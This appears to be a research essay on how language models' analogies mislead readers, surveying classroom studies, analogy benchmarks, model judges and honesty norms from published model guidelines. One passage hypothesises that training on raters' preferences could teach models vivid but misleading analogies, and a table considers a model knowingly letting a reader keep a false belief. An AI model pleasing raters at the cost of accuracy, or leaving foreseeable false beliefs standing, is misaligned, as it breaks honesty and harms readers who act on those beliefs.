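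Evaluators of explanations don't need to settle this dispute, because trying to write down a general rule may expose a weak inference either way. The reader of the wanted poster might be relying on something like "anything that helps people recognise a face stops helping once it is gone". That is false of a photograph someone has studied and remembers. But the evaluator can't be sure the reader had this rule in mind, and refuting a rule nobody believed would be no use.

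### Rewriting an invited inference as an argument

Applying these standards to an explanation may seem unfair, because someone who compares a vaccine to a wanted poster is explaining how the vaccine works and hasn't argued for anything. Walton and Hyra agree that only pointing out a similarity is not an argument, and that readers have to tell from the context whether the writer is arguing or explaining.

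The objection is right about the writer, but the reader has still drawn a conclusion, which may or may not have good support. An evaluator can write that conclusion out as an argument and test it without accusing the writer of having made it. For the wanted poster, the argument is:

- A vaccine is like a wanted poster.
- People stop recognising the robber once the poster comes down.
- So the immune system stops recognising the virus once the vaccine material clears.

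The critical questions show that the claim about the source is doubtful, because it is true only of people who need to look at the poster each time. A guard who remembers the face from a single photograph is a third case, and it leads to a different conclusion. The argument fails mainly because, as Bartha's tests show, taking down the poster matters only if people have no other record of the face, and the body has another record in its memory cells.

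The same method works on some of the other inferences from earlier examples:

| Invited inference | What makes it true in the source | Is the same true of the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide keeps rising while emissions exceed removal | Water that comes in and doesn't drain away stays in the bath | Yes, so the inference holds |
| Electricity leaks from a cut wire | Water can flow out of the pipe into the air | No, because air normally blocks the current |
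| Electrons attract each other | Gravity pulls any two masses together | No, because like charges repel |
| A heart weakens when it gets too full | A single muscle fibre can stretch past the length at which it pulls hardest | No, because a living heart's fibres don't stretch that far |

An evaluator who can fill in the last column could often have looked up the conclusion directly. The argument is still worth writing out because it shows which difference causes the error, and a caveat needs to explain that difference.

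The quality of an argument doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true. A reader might reason that posters fade in the sun, so protection against tetanus fades too. This is a bad argument, since nothing in the body corresponds to sunlight on paper, but the protection does fade, which is why people need boosters. The argument for the ether was much better, yet its conclusion was false. To learn what readers will wrongly believe, an evaluator therefore has to check the conclusions against the facts as well as test the arguments.

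### What this method misses

An evaluator can test only the inferences that someone has thought of. If an explanation compares a vaccine to a poster, an evaluator who concentrates on how long the vaccine lasts may not notice that the comparison also suggests it works immediately, as a poster does once it goes up. In fact, the body needs time to make the new cells. The evaluator may also miss ideas that readers add themselves and images evoked by a single word, such as "run-off".

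Omissions are a bigger problem. The method revealed the omission of memory cells only because a false inference depended on it. Often an omission leads to no definite inference. Someone who learns about blood flow from household plumbing may never think about the density of blood, and so hold no belief about it that an evaluator could rewrite. An evaluator who already knew that density matters could write "denser blood is no harder to pump" and show that it is false, but they would have found the omission before the test, from knowing how blood flows.

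*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* raises the same difficulty for the general guidelines in logic textbooks. Those guidelines are about weighing similarities and differences, and they don't help with relevant ones that nobody has mentioned. Comparing the plumbing more carefully with the explanation wouldn't help, because neither involves density. The evaluator has to start from the target and ask which of its important features the analogy leaves out.

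## How often do language models' analogies mislead, and why?

Chatbots often use analogies when explaining things to beginners. In spring 2024, students in an introductory physics course at a large American university had to explain the Morse potential curve as they would to a second grader (about seven years old). The curve shows how the energy of two bonded atoms depends on the distance between them. The students then gave a chatbot the same task. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) compared 839 explanations of each kind. The chatbots used an analogy in 806 of theirs (96%) and the students in 323 (38%).

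The chatbot used more than one analogy in 190 of its explanations, while the students did so in 37 of theirs. One answer compared the two atoms to people holding hands, Goldilocks finding the right bed, a stretched rubber band and a pair of magnets.

The students could think of analogies when they had to, since 805 of the 839 used one when asked to explain the curve in terms of an interest of their own, such as basketball or beekeeping. A request to write for a seven-year-old also encourages comparisons with friends and magnets, so chatbots may use fewer analogies in answers for adults.

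Sirnoorkar and colleagues did not systematically check whether the analogies were accurate. A preliminary look suggested that the chatbots' analogies were relatively correct, but the researchers say more work is needed to confirm this.

### Thirty analogies from GPT-4o

In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese high school physics and biology textbooks. The prompt included the textbook's text on the concept and asked for everyday objects that looked unlike the things in the concept but were related to each other in the same way. Three of the researchers then checked the analogies and sorted the errors they found into four types.

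They found no error in 16 of the 30 analogies. They then added four rules to the prompt to prevent the errors they had seen, including one against forcing similarities that don't exist, and generated 30 more analogies. Sixteen of these were also correct. Finally, they had GPT-4o pick the best of three candidates for each concept, and six of its ten picks were correct.

| Type of error | What is wrong | First prompt (30) | Revised prompt (30) | GPT-4o's picks (10) |
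|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy object paradox | The familiar objects break physical laws or common sense | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Inappropriate analogy | The analogy doesn't reflect the concept accurately, which leads to misconceptions | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Object confusion | One object has different roles in different places | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Logical contradiction | The text contradicts itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in the first column add up to more than 14 because some analogies had several.

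The share of these analogies that would mislead a reader could be lower or higher than almost half. It could be lower because someone who notices that a text contradicts itself may stop trusting it. Only the second type is defined by the misconceptions it causes, and it affected 7 of the first 30. The share could be higher because the researchers judged what the text said, and an analogy with no error in it can still lead a reader to a false inference.

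The sample is also small. Even if the 30 analogies were independent, the result would be compatible with a true share of correct analogies anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

How often analogies mislead seems to depend heavily on the subject. All five analogies GPT-4o picked for biology were correct. Of the five for physics, three were wrong, one was correct but relied on imaginary objects, and one was an example rather than an analogy. Shao and colleagues suggest that biology is easier because it deals with concrete structures with particular functions, while much of physics consists of abstract quantities and formulas.

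### What students learned from them

The researchers then tested the analogies in class with students aged 15 to 17, using four concepts the students had not yet studied. They considered the analogies for the two biology concepts, blood sugar regulation and the immune response, correct and satisfying. The analogy for wave-particle duality was the imaginative one, and the analogy for nuclear fission and fusion was incorrect. Every student received the textbook's explanations, and half also received the analogies, placed before the textbook's text. All students had 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. After the exclusion of five students who left too many questions blank, each group had 22 students.

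The students with analogies did better on the biology questions (p = 0.042; chance alone would produce such a difference about 4% of the time), but not significantly better in physics. On fission and fusion, where the analogy was wrong, they did no better than the other group on any of the five questions, and some of them noticed the mistakes. Four of these students gave interviews, and all said that the textbook's physics explanations were short enough to follow without help. The biology explanations were long, so an analogy helped by giving an overview.

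On one biology question, however, the share of correct answers was 0.27 lower among students who had read the analogy, a difference of about six students out of 22. The question was about plasma cells, which release antibodies against germs. The wrong answers from students who had read the analogy suggest that some of them thought plasma cells also recognise the germ's antigens. According to the textbook, other cells do that, such as B cells. The analogy covered the release of antibodies but left out how antigens are recognised.

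As with the wanted poster, readers seem to have filled a gap in the analogy themselves, though here the missing information was on the same handout. Two of the four students interviewed said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear.

A gap of six students on one of 20 questions could be due to chance. The wrong answers fit what the analogy left out, but the researchers came up with that explanation after seeing the results, so it is less convincing than if they had predicted it.

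Students with the analogies were also significantly more confident in both subjects. The difference was clearest for wave-particle duality, where their answers were not significantly better. Shao and colleagues describe this as overconfidence. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups, including the students who read only the textbook. The analogies seem to have made students more confident without helping them judge which of their answers were right.

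The test can't separate the effect of an analogy from that of a second explanation, because the group that saw the analogy also had more to read. A third group, given an extra plain explanation instead of the analogy, would have helped separate the two effects.

### What teachers corrected

In a follow-up at the same school, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each used generated analogies in one class for a week and taught a second class as usual. They had 13 analogies to choose from, used six, and changed three of those.

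In some cases, a teacher anticipated a false inference. GPT-4o compared the way proteins speed up reactions to a high-speed elevator. The biology teacher dropped this analogy because elevators also carry things, and the class was learning about proteins that transport substances. The teacher kept a conveyor belt as the analogy for transport. The elevator analogy contained nothing false and might have worked well in a different lesson.

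The same teacher rejected GPT-4o's analogy between combining building materials and the reaction that joins amino acids into a protein. Each join releases a water molecule, which has no counterpart in combining building materials. The teacher instead described knocking down the walls between three classrooms. Two walls are removed, just as two water molecules are when three amino acids join.

The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a homework assignment. The biology teacher also saw better homework, but no clear difference on simple concepts. Both teachers knew which class had the analogies, and each subject had only one pair of classes. No class received uncorrected analogies, so the study can't show how much the corrections helped.

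Later, six teachers from five schools tried a tool that generated analogies for their lessons. They generated 141 analogies and marked between 20% and 60% as useless, depending on the teacher. They were judging the analogies for lesson planning, and an analogy can be useless for that without being false.

The classroom evidence is limited and covers only models from 2024. GPT-4o's error rates shouldn't be applied to current models, which know more and reason better. Several studies from 2026 test newer models, but on related skills such as completing word analogies. They don't measure how often a current model's explanation leaves a reader with a false belief. They are more useful for understanding why analogies go wrong.

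### Do models choose sources for the wrong reasons?

The source of an analogy should work in the same way as the target, but a model may choose one because it is familiar or because it shares words and objects with the target. *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with short stories. In one question, the first story was about acid in rainwater that breaks down rock, in which plants then grow. The analogous story was about seawater that erodes metal, on which corals then thrive. The lure was a story about plant roots that break up rock. It shares plants, rock and acid with the first story, but its events are connected differently. The other two options were unrelated stories, or "easy" wrong answers.

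| Who chose | Analogous story | Similar-looking story | Unrelated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% |

People chose the analogous story 86% of the time. This is good evidence that surface similarity distracted 2023 models when they compared texts. The same models did better when they wrote stories themselves. Without examples to imitate, ChatGPT wrote what raters considered an analogy 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 76% of the time.

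Later models have matched people on a different set of stories. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems in which both candidate stories have the same characters and similar events, but only one has the same pattern of cause and effect as the original. In one candidate, for example, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin because of an unfair decision, and in the other the explosion comes before the decision. GPT-4o chose correctly 82% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, 85%, the same as people. The two candidates were about equally similar to the original on the surface, so these results don't show that the models would now avoid choosing the lures in StoryAnalogy.

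High average scores can also hide a dependence on irrelevant details. Inani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first but only 61% of the time when it came second. The order did not affect people's performance.

The evidence about familiarity is less direct. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models reuse well-known analogies from their training data and imitate how good explanations sound, so they may leave out conditions and caveats. The paper doesn't measure any of this. In its example, the model compares the brain to a computer and does mention a difference between them.

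In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, short stories and metaphorical sentences and asked for ten varied analogies to each. The answers usually drew on only about two kinds of subject. Grok-4.5 had the widest range, with an average of 3.5. Asking for variety widened the range somewhat but tended to lower the quality of the analogies, as judged by another model.

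Drawing analogies from the same few subjects can be useful, since teachers can learn where a standard analogy fails. But if a standard analogy misleads, as comparing the atom to the solar system does, models will repeat it to very many readers.

There is also evidence that newer models do more than repeat the most accessible words. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six models complete word analogies such as "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?" People rated most of the models' answers slightly higher than human ones, with GPT-5-mini ahead by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models relied less than people did on common, easily accessible words, and often gave good answers that no human participant had given. But their advantage came mainly from people's many poor answers, and it disappeared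 when the researchers compared only the most common answers.

The evidence that models choose poor sources for their analogies is fairly strong for older models that compared stories, but weak for current models that write explanations. People have the same tendency. Students who explained the Morse curve used springs more than almost anything else, and the picture in front of them contained a spring.

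### Do models match the parts badly?

Even with a good source, an explanation can go wrong if it pairs the wrong parts. *Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCAR, a test built from 400 analogies, most of them scientific. The model gets two lists and must match the items that correspond. For a camera and an eye, it must match film to retina, diaphragm to iris, aperture to pupil, lens to lens, and the camera's black paint to the choroid, a dark layer behind the retina. An answer counts as correct only if every pair is right.

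GPT-4 got 58.5% of the English analogies completely right, or 64% with a worked example and background information. The human score, averaged from only two graduate students, was 83%. GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of simple word analogies, so success on those doesn't guarantee that a model can match two whole systems.

Another figure from the same paper is closer to what happens in an explanation. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct pairs and asked it to explain why each one matched. Only 69% of its explanations were accurate, and the researchers had to correct the other 495. The errors didn't come from the choice of source or the pairing, because people had already supplied both.

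The errors in GPT-4o's classroom analogies also suggest weak mapping. Seven of the first 30 analogies had "object confusion", in which one object plays several parts. This resembles a breach of the one-to-one correspondence that people normally keep to.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for the source of such failures inside smaller models, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models completed analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" with a name. The researchers first checked that a model knew who had written each book, and removed questions that it could answer without the first pair.

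They then tried to read information from the model's internal states while it worked. The relation "author of" was usually detectable when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, the relation was missing much more often, although facts about the individual names were still present.

In some cases the model seems to have found the relation but failed to apply it, a step people usually find easy once they have worked out the relation. The researchers took questions the model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from a question it had got right, which changed the model's behaviour in up to 38.4% of cases. In up to 38.1% of the remaining cases, they could correct the answer by moving information from one position inside the model to another.

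For stories, Lee and colleagues used StoryAnalogy questions with only two options, the analogous story and a similar-looking one. When a model chose correctly, its internal representations of the story in the question and the analogous story lined up more closely, part by part, than when it chose wrongly.

These experiments are stronger evidence of a cause than test scores are, because the researchers intervened and saw the answers change. But the models were small, and completing a sentence about an author is a very different task from explaining the immune system.

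Larger and newer models may well do better. Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, repeated the matching test with 12 more recent models and found that models explained an analogy better when the prompt listed the parts to be matched. Models still have some difficulty with unusual material. Chen, Wang and Wang (October 2026), in *ARCANA*, reported that a range of models did clearly worse than people at mapping real objects and physical events onto abstract grid puzzles. This result may not tell us much about prose explanations, which are more like what models see in training.

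For models from 2023 to 2025, weak mapping is the best supported of the possible causes. The evidence comes from matching tests, errors in real explanations, and experiments on the models themselves.

### Matching too much or too little

The physics teacher in the classroom study thought GPT-4o went wrong because it tried to find a match for everything. The chain reaction in nuclear fission is easy to compare to falling dominoes, since each event sets off the next, but the conversion of mass into energy has no obvious everyday counterpart. A model that has to explain the whole concept with one analogy may invent a counterpart for that conversion.

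This is plausible, especially since the prompt contained a textbook passage that covered several features at once. Shao and colleagues later asked for analogies about a single aspect of a concept and say this can produce correct and engaging ones, but they don't report error counts for the two methods side by side. When they only told GPT-4o not to force similarities, the number of inappropriate analogies stayed at seven. Either forced matches weren't the main problem, or an instruction wasn't enough to prevent them. The evidence for this cause is therefore one teacher's diagnosis and some encouraging experience with single-aspect prompts.

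Analogies that match fewer features also have a drawback, because they leave more out. In *Exploring AI-powered Multimodal Analogies for Science Education*, Sehgal, Bhavya and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the wall of a plant cell. GPT-4 compared it to the high, thick stone walls of a castle, which keep out invaders. A reader could easily conclude that nothing gets through a cell wall. When the researchers showed Claude 3 Sonnet a picture of this analogy, it suggested adding small gates or porous sections, because cell walls let certain molecules pass.

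The castle analogy fits a few features naturally, but it doesn't cover enough for a reader who wants to know how a plant cell takes in water. Limiting an analogy to one aspect works only if the rest of the explanation covers the others in plain words and the reader gets that far, which the students who skipped the textbook did not.

### Does the model know the subject?

Some analogies mislead because of ordinary factual errors. If a model is wrong about the target, it will probably produce an analogy that fits the error. It can also be wrong about the source, as in the eight analogies whose objects broke physical laws or common sense.

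Removing the analogies from models' answers would not have prevented all such errors, because models also made them without analogies. Sirnoorkar and colleagues reproduce one explanation without an analogy in which the chatbot wrote that the Morse curve "reaches a maximum at the equilibrium distance", when the curve has its minimum there.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem, though. Background information raised GPT-4's score on SCAR only from 58.5% to 63%. The small models that failed to complete the analogy about *1984* had already shown that they knew who wrote the novel. And GPT-4o had the textbook's text in its prompt when it wrote its analogy for the immune response, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why it left out the recognition of antigens.

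Better knowledge should reduce factual errors in newer models' analogies, and probably already has. It will reduce omissions less, because a model that can correctly state which cells recognise antigens can still write an analogy that leaves those cells out.

### Do readers reward misleading analogies?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer a vivid analogy to an accurate but dull explanation, this training could teach models to use analogies even when the analogies are misleading. Raters who have been misled don't know it, so their ratings won't reflect the harm.

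The classroom test supports part of this argument, since analogies made students more confident even where they did not significantly improve their answers. People may well give higher ratings to explanations that make them feel they understand. But the students didn't rate the analogies against plain explanations, and the study did not involve training a model.

People also differ in how much they like vivid analogies. The two teachers enjoyed some of GPT-4o's but called many overcomplicated and unnecessary, and said a picture or an animation would explain some of the concepts better. A model trained on teachers' ratings might therefore behave differently from one trained on beginners' ratings.

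This possible cause has the least evidence. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one on beginners' ratings and one on ratings from experts who had checked what readers would be likely to conclude from each analogy. They could then count the false beliefs that new readers form from each copy's explanations.

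## Is a misleading analogy a failure of honesty?

A model can't be responsible for every false conclusion that readers draw from its analogies. Some people misread clear sentences, and others already hold a false belief and find support for it in whatever they read. But if a model uses a comparison that leads most readers to the same mistake, it is hard to blame only the readers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

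Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It rules out white lies and false impressions that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framing. Anthropic also wants Claude to share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this.

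A model that compared a vaccine to a wanted poster to make someone skip a booster would clearly break the rule about false impressions, but a model that only meant to explain how the immune system recognises a virus would not. The rule is less clear about a model that expects the reader to draw the wrong conclusion and lets it happen.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. A misleading analogy made of true sentences might meet that requirement but could still conflict with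 two of the other values, because minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and supporting human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

OpenAI's five values don't mention analogies, and neither does the constitution's list of what Claude should pay attention to to be helpful. Applying either document to an analogy therefore takes some interpretation. OpenAI seems to expect this, because it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address".

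In both documents, a good answer depends on the reader's purpose. The constitution distinguishes what people ask for from their "final goals", the deeper reasons for asking. According to a Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more carefully. Both would count against giving only the wanted-poster analogy to an adult deciding whether to have a booster.

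### Lying, misleading and simplifying

In a 2012 book, the philosopher Jennifer Saul defined lying as saying something you believe to be false while vouching for its truth. The definition excludes metaphor. "A vaccine shows your immune system a wanted poster" is literally false, but nobody is meant to take it literally, so it isn't a lie.

Analogies still have to be honest. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a strict personal code of honesty with an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate. That exception doesn't cover explanatory analogies, because readers take them as sincere accounts of how something works.

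People can also mislead without lying. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver concludes that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, since the remark would otherwise be useless. If the passer-by knows the garage is closed, the sentence is true but misleading.

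For Grice, something is an implicature of this kind only if the hearer has to assume the speaker believes it in order to make sense of the remark as cooperative. The inference that protection ends when the vaccine material clears fails this test, because the wanted-poster analogy makes sense as an answer to how vaccines work whether or not the speaker believes that. If the person had asked how long a vaccine lasts and the model had replied only that it's like a wanted poster, the reply would make sense only as a claim about duration, and the same false inference would be an implicature.

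Many false inferences that readers draw from analogies are more like side effects of the explanation, not things the model implied in Grice's sense. It is still correct to say that the analogy misled the reader because, as Saul points out, people can mislead by accident, though they can't lie by accident.

Saul gives a counterexample to the view, which some people hold, that misleading is less wrong than lying because hearers draw the false conclusion themselves. A cook who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy has used peanut oil in the meal. When the guest asks about peanuts, the cook truthfully answers that there are none in it. This is no better than falsely saying that the meal is safe. Because the cook wants the guest to die, the example doesn't settle how to judge a speaker who means no harm.

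#### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often use descriptions that they know to be untrue. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as points that take up no room and don't attract one another:

```
P × V = n × R × T
```

P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, but for air at ordinary pressure the law is still accurate to within 1%. It fails badly when the gas is squeezed enough for the molecules' own size to matter.

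The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such descriptions "felicitous falsehoods". They help people understand a subject because they bring out features that matter and because their inaccuracies make no difference for the purpose at hand. Elgin calls such descriptions "true enough".

This is a good defence of simplification, and it covers many analogies. But engineers who use the gas law know that it is an idealisation, and can look up the pressure at which it stops working. A beginner who reads about the wanted poster knows that a vaccine isn't a poster, but not which conclusions about posters fail for vaccines. The model can usually identify those conclusions, so it, rather than the reader, has to judge whether the analogy is true enough.

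### How much should a model correct?

On a strict view, a speaker who can foresee a false inference and doesn't prevent it has misled the listener, whatever the speaker intended. The passer-by may not intend to send the driver to a closed garage, but could prevent it in a few words. The model also chose the comparison. A false belief about vaccines that comes from the poster wouldn't exist without the model's answer, so the model has done more than fail to correct something the reader already believed. And because the same model talks to a great many people, a mistake that only a small share of them make can still affect thousands.

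If it is dishonest to leave any foreseeable mistake uncorrected, as the strict view holds, then nobody can honestly use an analogy, because a capable model can foresee an almost unlimited number of mistakes. For example, someone might conclude from the wanted poster that vaccines offer a reward, or that they work only on viruses that have already done harm.

On the lenient view, adults already know that every analogy breaks down somewhere. Constant caveats make an explanation longer and harder to follow, they hide the ones that matter, and readers may forget them anyway. Askell and colleagues have a similar worry about caution in general. They don't want Claude to help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", and they warn that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more widely. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when discussing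 emotional topics might learn that it cares more about "covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". A rule to attach a disclaimer to every analogy could plausibly have the same effect.

But the lenient view leaves too much to readers. They can know that every analogy breaks down somewhere without knowing where a particular one does. The medical students reasoned about blood flow as if it ran through rigid pipes, even though they knew that blood vessels aren't rigid.

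### Likely, false and important

A more workable standard is that a model should correct a false inference if a good share of people in the reader's position would draw it and it bears on what the reader asked or will probably do.

The following two cases are hypothetical. In the first, a tourist standing in a rift valley in Iceland asks a chatbot what formed it.

> The earth's outer shell is broken into huge plates, and two of them meet in Iceland. They are like rafts drifting apart on a pond, and the ground cracks between them.

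The rock under the plates is almost entirely solid, though hot enough to flow very slowly, but the tourist will probably conclude that it is liquid. Nothing the tourist wants to know or do depends on this mistake, so the model doesn't have to correct it. The model could add the five words "on very slowly flowing rock", but an answer without them isn't dishonest. If the person were revising for a geology exam, the model should add them.

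In the second case, a doctor has prescribed an asthma patient a steroid inhaler to use every morning and evening, and a reliever inhaler for attacks. The patient asks how the steroid works.

> Asthma keeps the inside of your airways inflamed. The steroid works like a fire extinguisher. It puts out the inflammation, so you can breathe more easily.

People use a fire extinguisher only when there is a fire, so the patient may stop using the steroid after a good week and reach for it during an attack. Both would be mistakes, because this kind of inhaler works gradually, through regular use, and doesn't open the airways quickly. The prescription will stop some patients from drawing the inference, but others will feel well and decide they no longer need the steroid.

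Here the model should say something like "Use it every day, even when you feel well, and keep your reliever for attacks." Comparing the steroid to brushing your teeth would also avoid the problem, but it might suggest that missing a few days doesn't matter much.

The correct way to use a steroid inhaler depends on the prescription. Some inhalers combine a steroid with a fast-acting drug, and doctors tell certain patients to use them when symptoms appear. If it's unclear which inhaler a patient has, the model should ask, or tell them to follow the instructions that came with it.

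A model may get a second chance to correct the false inference if the patient later asks a question that assumes it, such as "I feel fine now, so where should I keep the steroid until I need it again?" OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. But a patient who thinks the explanation was clear may never write back.

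#### Harder cases

Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The two cases above have the same weakness.

What the reader wants is often unclear. Someone who types "how do vaccines work?" might be a curious teenager or might have a booster appointment tomorrow. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, but here several are plausible. It then makes sense to consider how much a correction would burden a reader who doesn't need it. A sentence saying that protection can outlast the vaccine material, and that how long it lasts depends on the disease, would take the teenager little time to read and could matter a great deal to the person with the appointment.

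An inference can also be unlikely but very dangerous. If one patient in a hundred would conclude something that could kill them, most people would want the model to correct it. The threshold for "likely" has to fall as the harm gets more serious, and an evaluation needs some way of scoring likelihood and severity together.

### When the model doesn't know

A model can mislead a reader without deceiving anyone if it doesn't know that an inference is false. The same sentence about a fire extinguisher could come from several failures. In the table, a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly when asked about it directly.

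| What led to the answer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The model chose the comparison so that the patient would skip doses | Deception |
| It knew that daily use was necessary and expected the patient to conclude otherwise, but left this standing | Dishonesty by the strict view, and by the middle standard too, because the inference is important |
| It knew that daily use was necessary but didn't take into account what the patient would conclude | Poor explanation |
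| It didn't know that daily use was necessary | Factual error |

The patient is equally badly off in every row, but the remedies differ, and better medical knowledge would fix only the problem in the last row. The third row's problem may be the most common in current models, though nobody has measured this. GPT-4o's classroom analogy for the immune response probably belongs in that row, since the model had the textbook passage in its prompt and still left out how the body recognises antigens.

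An answer alone rarely shows which failure produced it. Someone could ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether patients can stop using a steroid inhaler once they feel well. A wrong reply would point to a factual error. Even if a correct reply ruled that out, it wouldn't show whether the model had considered what the patient would likely conclude when it wrote about the extinguisher.

Ignorance isn't always a complete excuse. OpenAI includes being truthful about uncertainty in honesty, and a model fails to do this if it is unsure how often the patient should use the inhaler but explains it with complete confidence.

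## How well can raters and software detect a misleading analogy?

To reduce misleading analogies in a model's explanations, developers first need a way to find them. Experts can check some of the explanations, but a popular chatbot writes far more than they could read, so developers would probably also use software, most likely another language model.

An evaluator can rate the analogy as a whole, look for faulty reasoning, or list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from it and check each one.

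| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the whole analogy | The source and the target, sometimes with the explanation | A score | Which conclusion is false |
| Looking for faulty reasoning | An argument that someone has put into words | The name of a fallacy, or questions that test the argument | Conclusions that the text leaves to the reader |
| Checking each inference | The explanation and reliable facts about the target | A list of false inferences and, with a reader test, how many people draw them | Inferences that nobody thought to list |

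### Rating the whole analogy

Barakat and Kochmar asked 12 models to suggest familiar things to compare with a given concept, such as a factory for a cell. Each model gave 20 suggestions per concept, in order of preference. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rated the comparisons from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on three scales. Coherence is whether a comparison makes intuitive sense, mapping soundness is whether the parts and relations of the familiar thing correspond to those of the concept, and explanatory power is whether the comparison would help a learner.

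| Comparison | Coherence | Mapping soundness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's first suggestion | 2.46 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| The suggestion that another model preferred | 2.44 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| The suggestion closest in meaning to the target | 1.96 | 1.55 | 1.48 |

According to Claude, the models' comparisons made intuitive sense more often than their parts matched. This is worrying because a reader has little reason to question a comparison that feels natural. The differences between models were smaller. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average over the three scales, at 2.12, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 1.68.

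The last row shows that a simple automatic filter can make things worse. Software can measure how close two phrases are in meaning, but a good analogy may draw on a completely different subject.

#### How far do raters agree?

These scores are useful only if the judge is reliable. To test this, seven graduate students in AI and business rated 45 comparisons, three for each of 15 concepts, on the same scales. They also ranked the three comparisons for each concept by how useful they would be to a learner.

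Barakat and Kochmar measured agreement among the students with Krippendorff's alpha:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

Alpha is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. For mapping soundness it was 0.34, so the students' disagreement was about two-thirds of what would be expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

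To compare Claude with each student, they used Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two raters order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Scale | Agreement among students (alpha) | Claude and each student (average rho) | Lowest and highest rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.58 |
| Mapping soundness | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
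| Explanatory power | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.68 |

The two values of 0.34 match by coincidence, because rho and alpha measure different things. If Claude scored every comparison exactly one point higher than a student did, rho would be 1, but every pair of scores would count as a disagreement in alpha. The square of rho, a rough measure of how much two raters have in common, is about 0.12 for mapping soundness, so a student's ordering accounts for only about 12% of the variation in Claude's.

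Raters agreed least on the scale most closely related to false inferences. A single rating, whether from a student or from Claude, is weak evidence of whether a particular analogy is sound. An average over thousands of analogies could still show that one model does better than another, as long as the raters' mistakes don't all go in the same direction.

Rankings were more consistent. Alpha for the students' rankings was 0.48, and Claude's order correlated significantly with that of six of the seven students. Barakat and Kochmar conclude that a model judge is better at comparing analogies than at giving them absolute scores. Comparison may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, although the better of two analogies can still mislead.

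An analogy can mislead even when raters agree perfectly about it. All seven students ranked the three comparisons for platelets, the cell fragments that stop bleeding, in the same order. One of them, "tiny repair crew", consistently scored high for coherence and explanatory power. But it could mislead readers, because platelets become part of the plug that seals the wound, while a repair crew leaves when the work is done.

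#### What the scales leave out

The students could miss such a problem because of how they were instructed to rate mapping soundness. They were to list the key elements of the target, look for something in the source with a similar role, and lower the score for elements without a counterpart. This is a good way to find omissions. For the wanted poster, a student who listed memory cells would find no counterpart.

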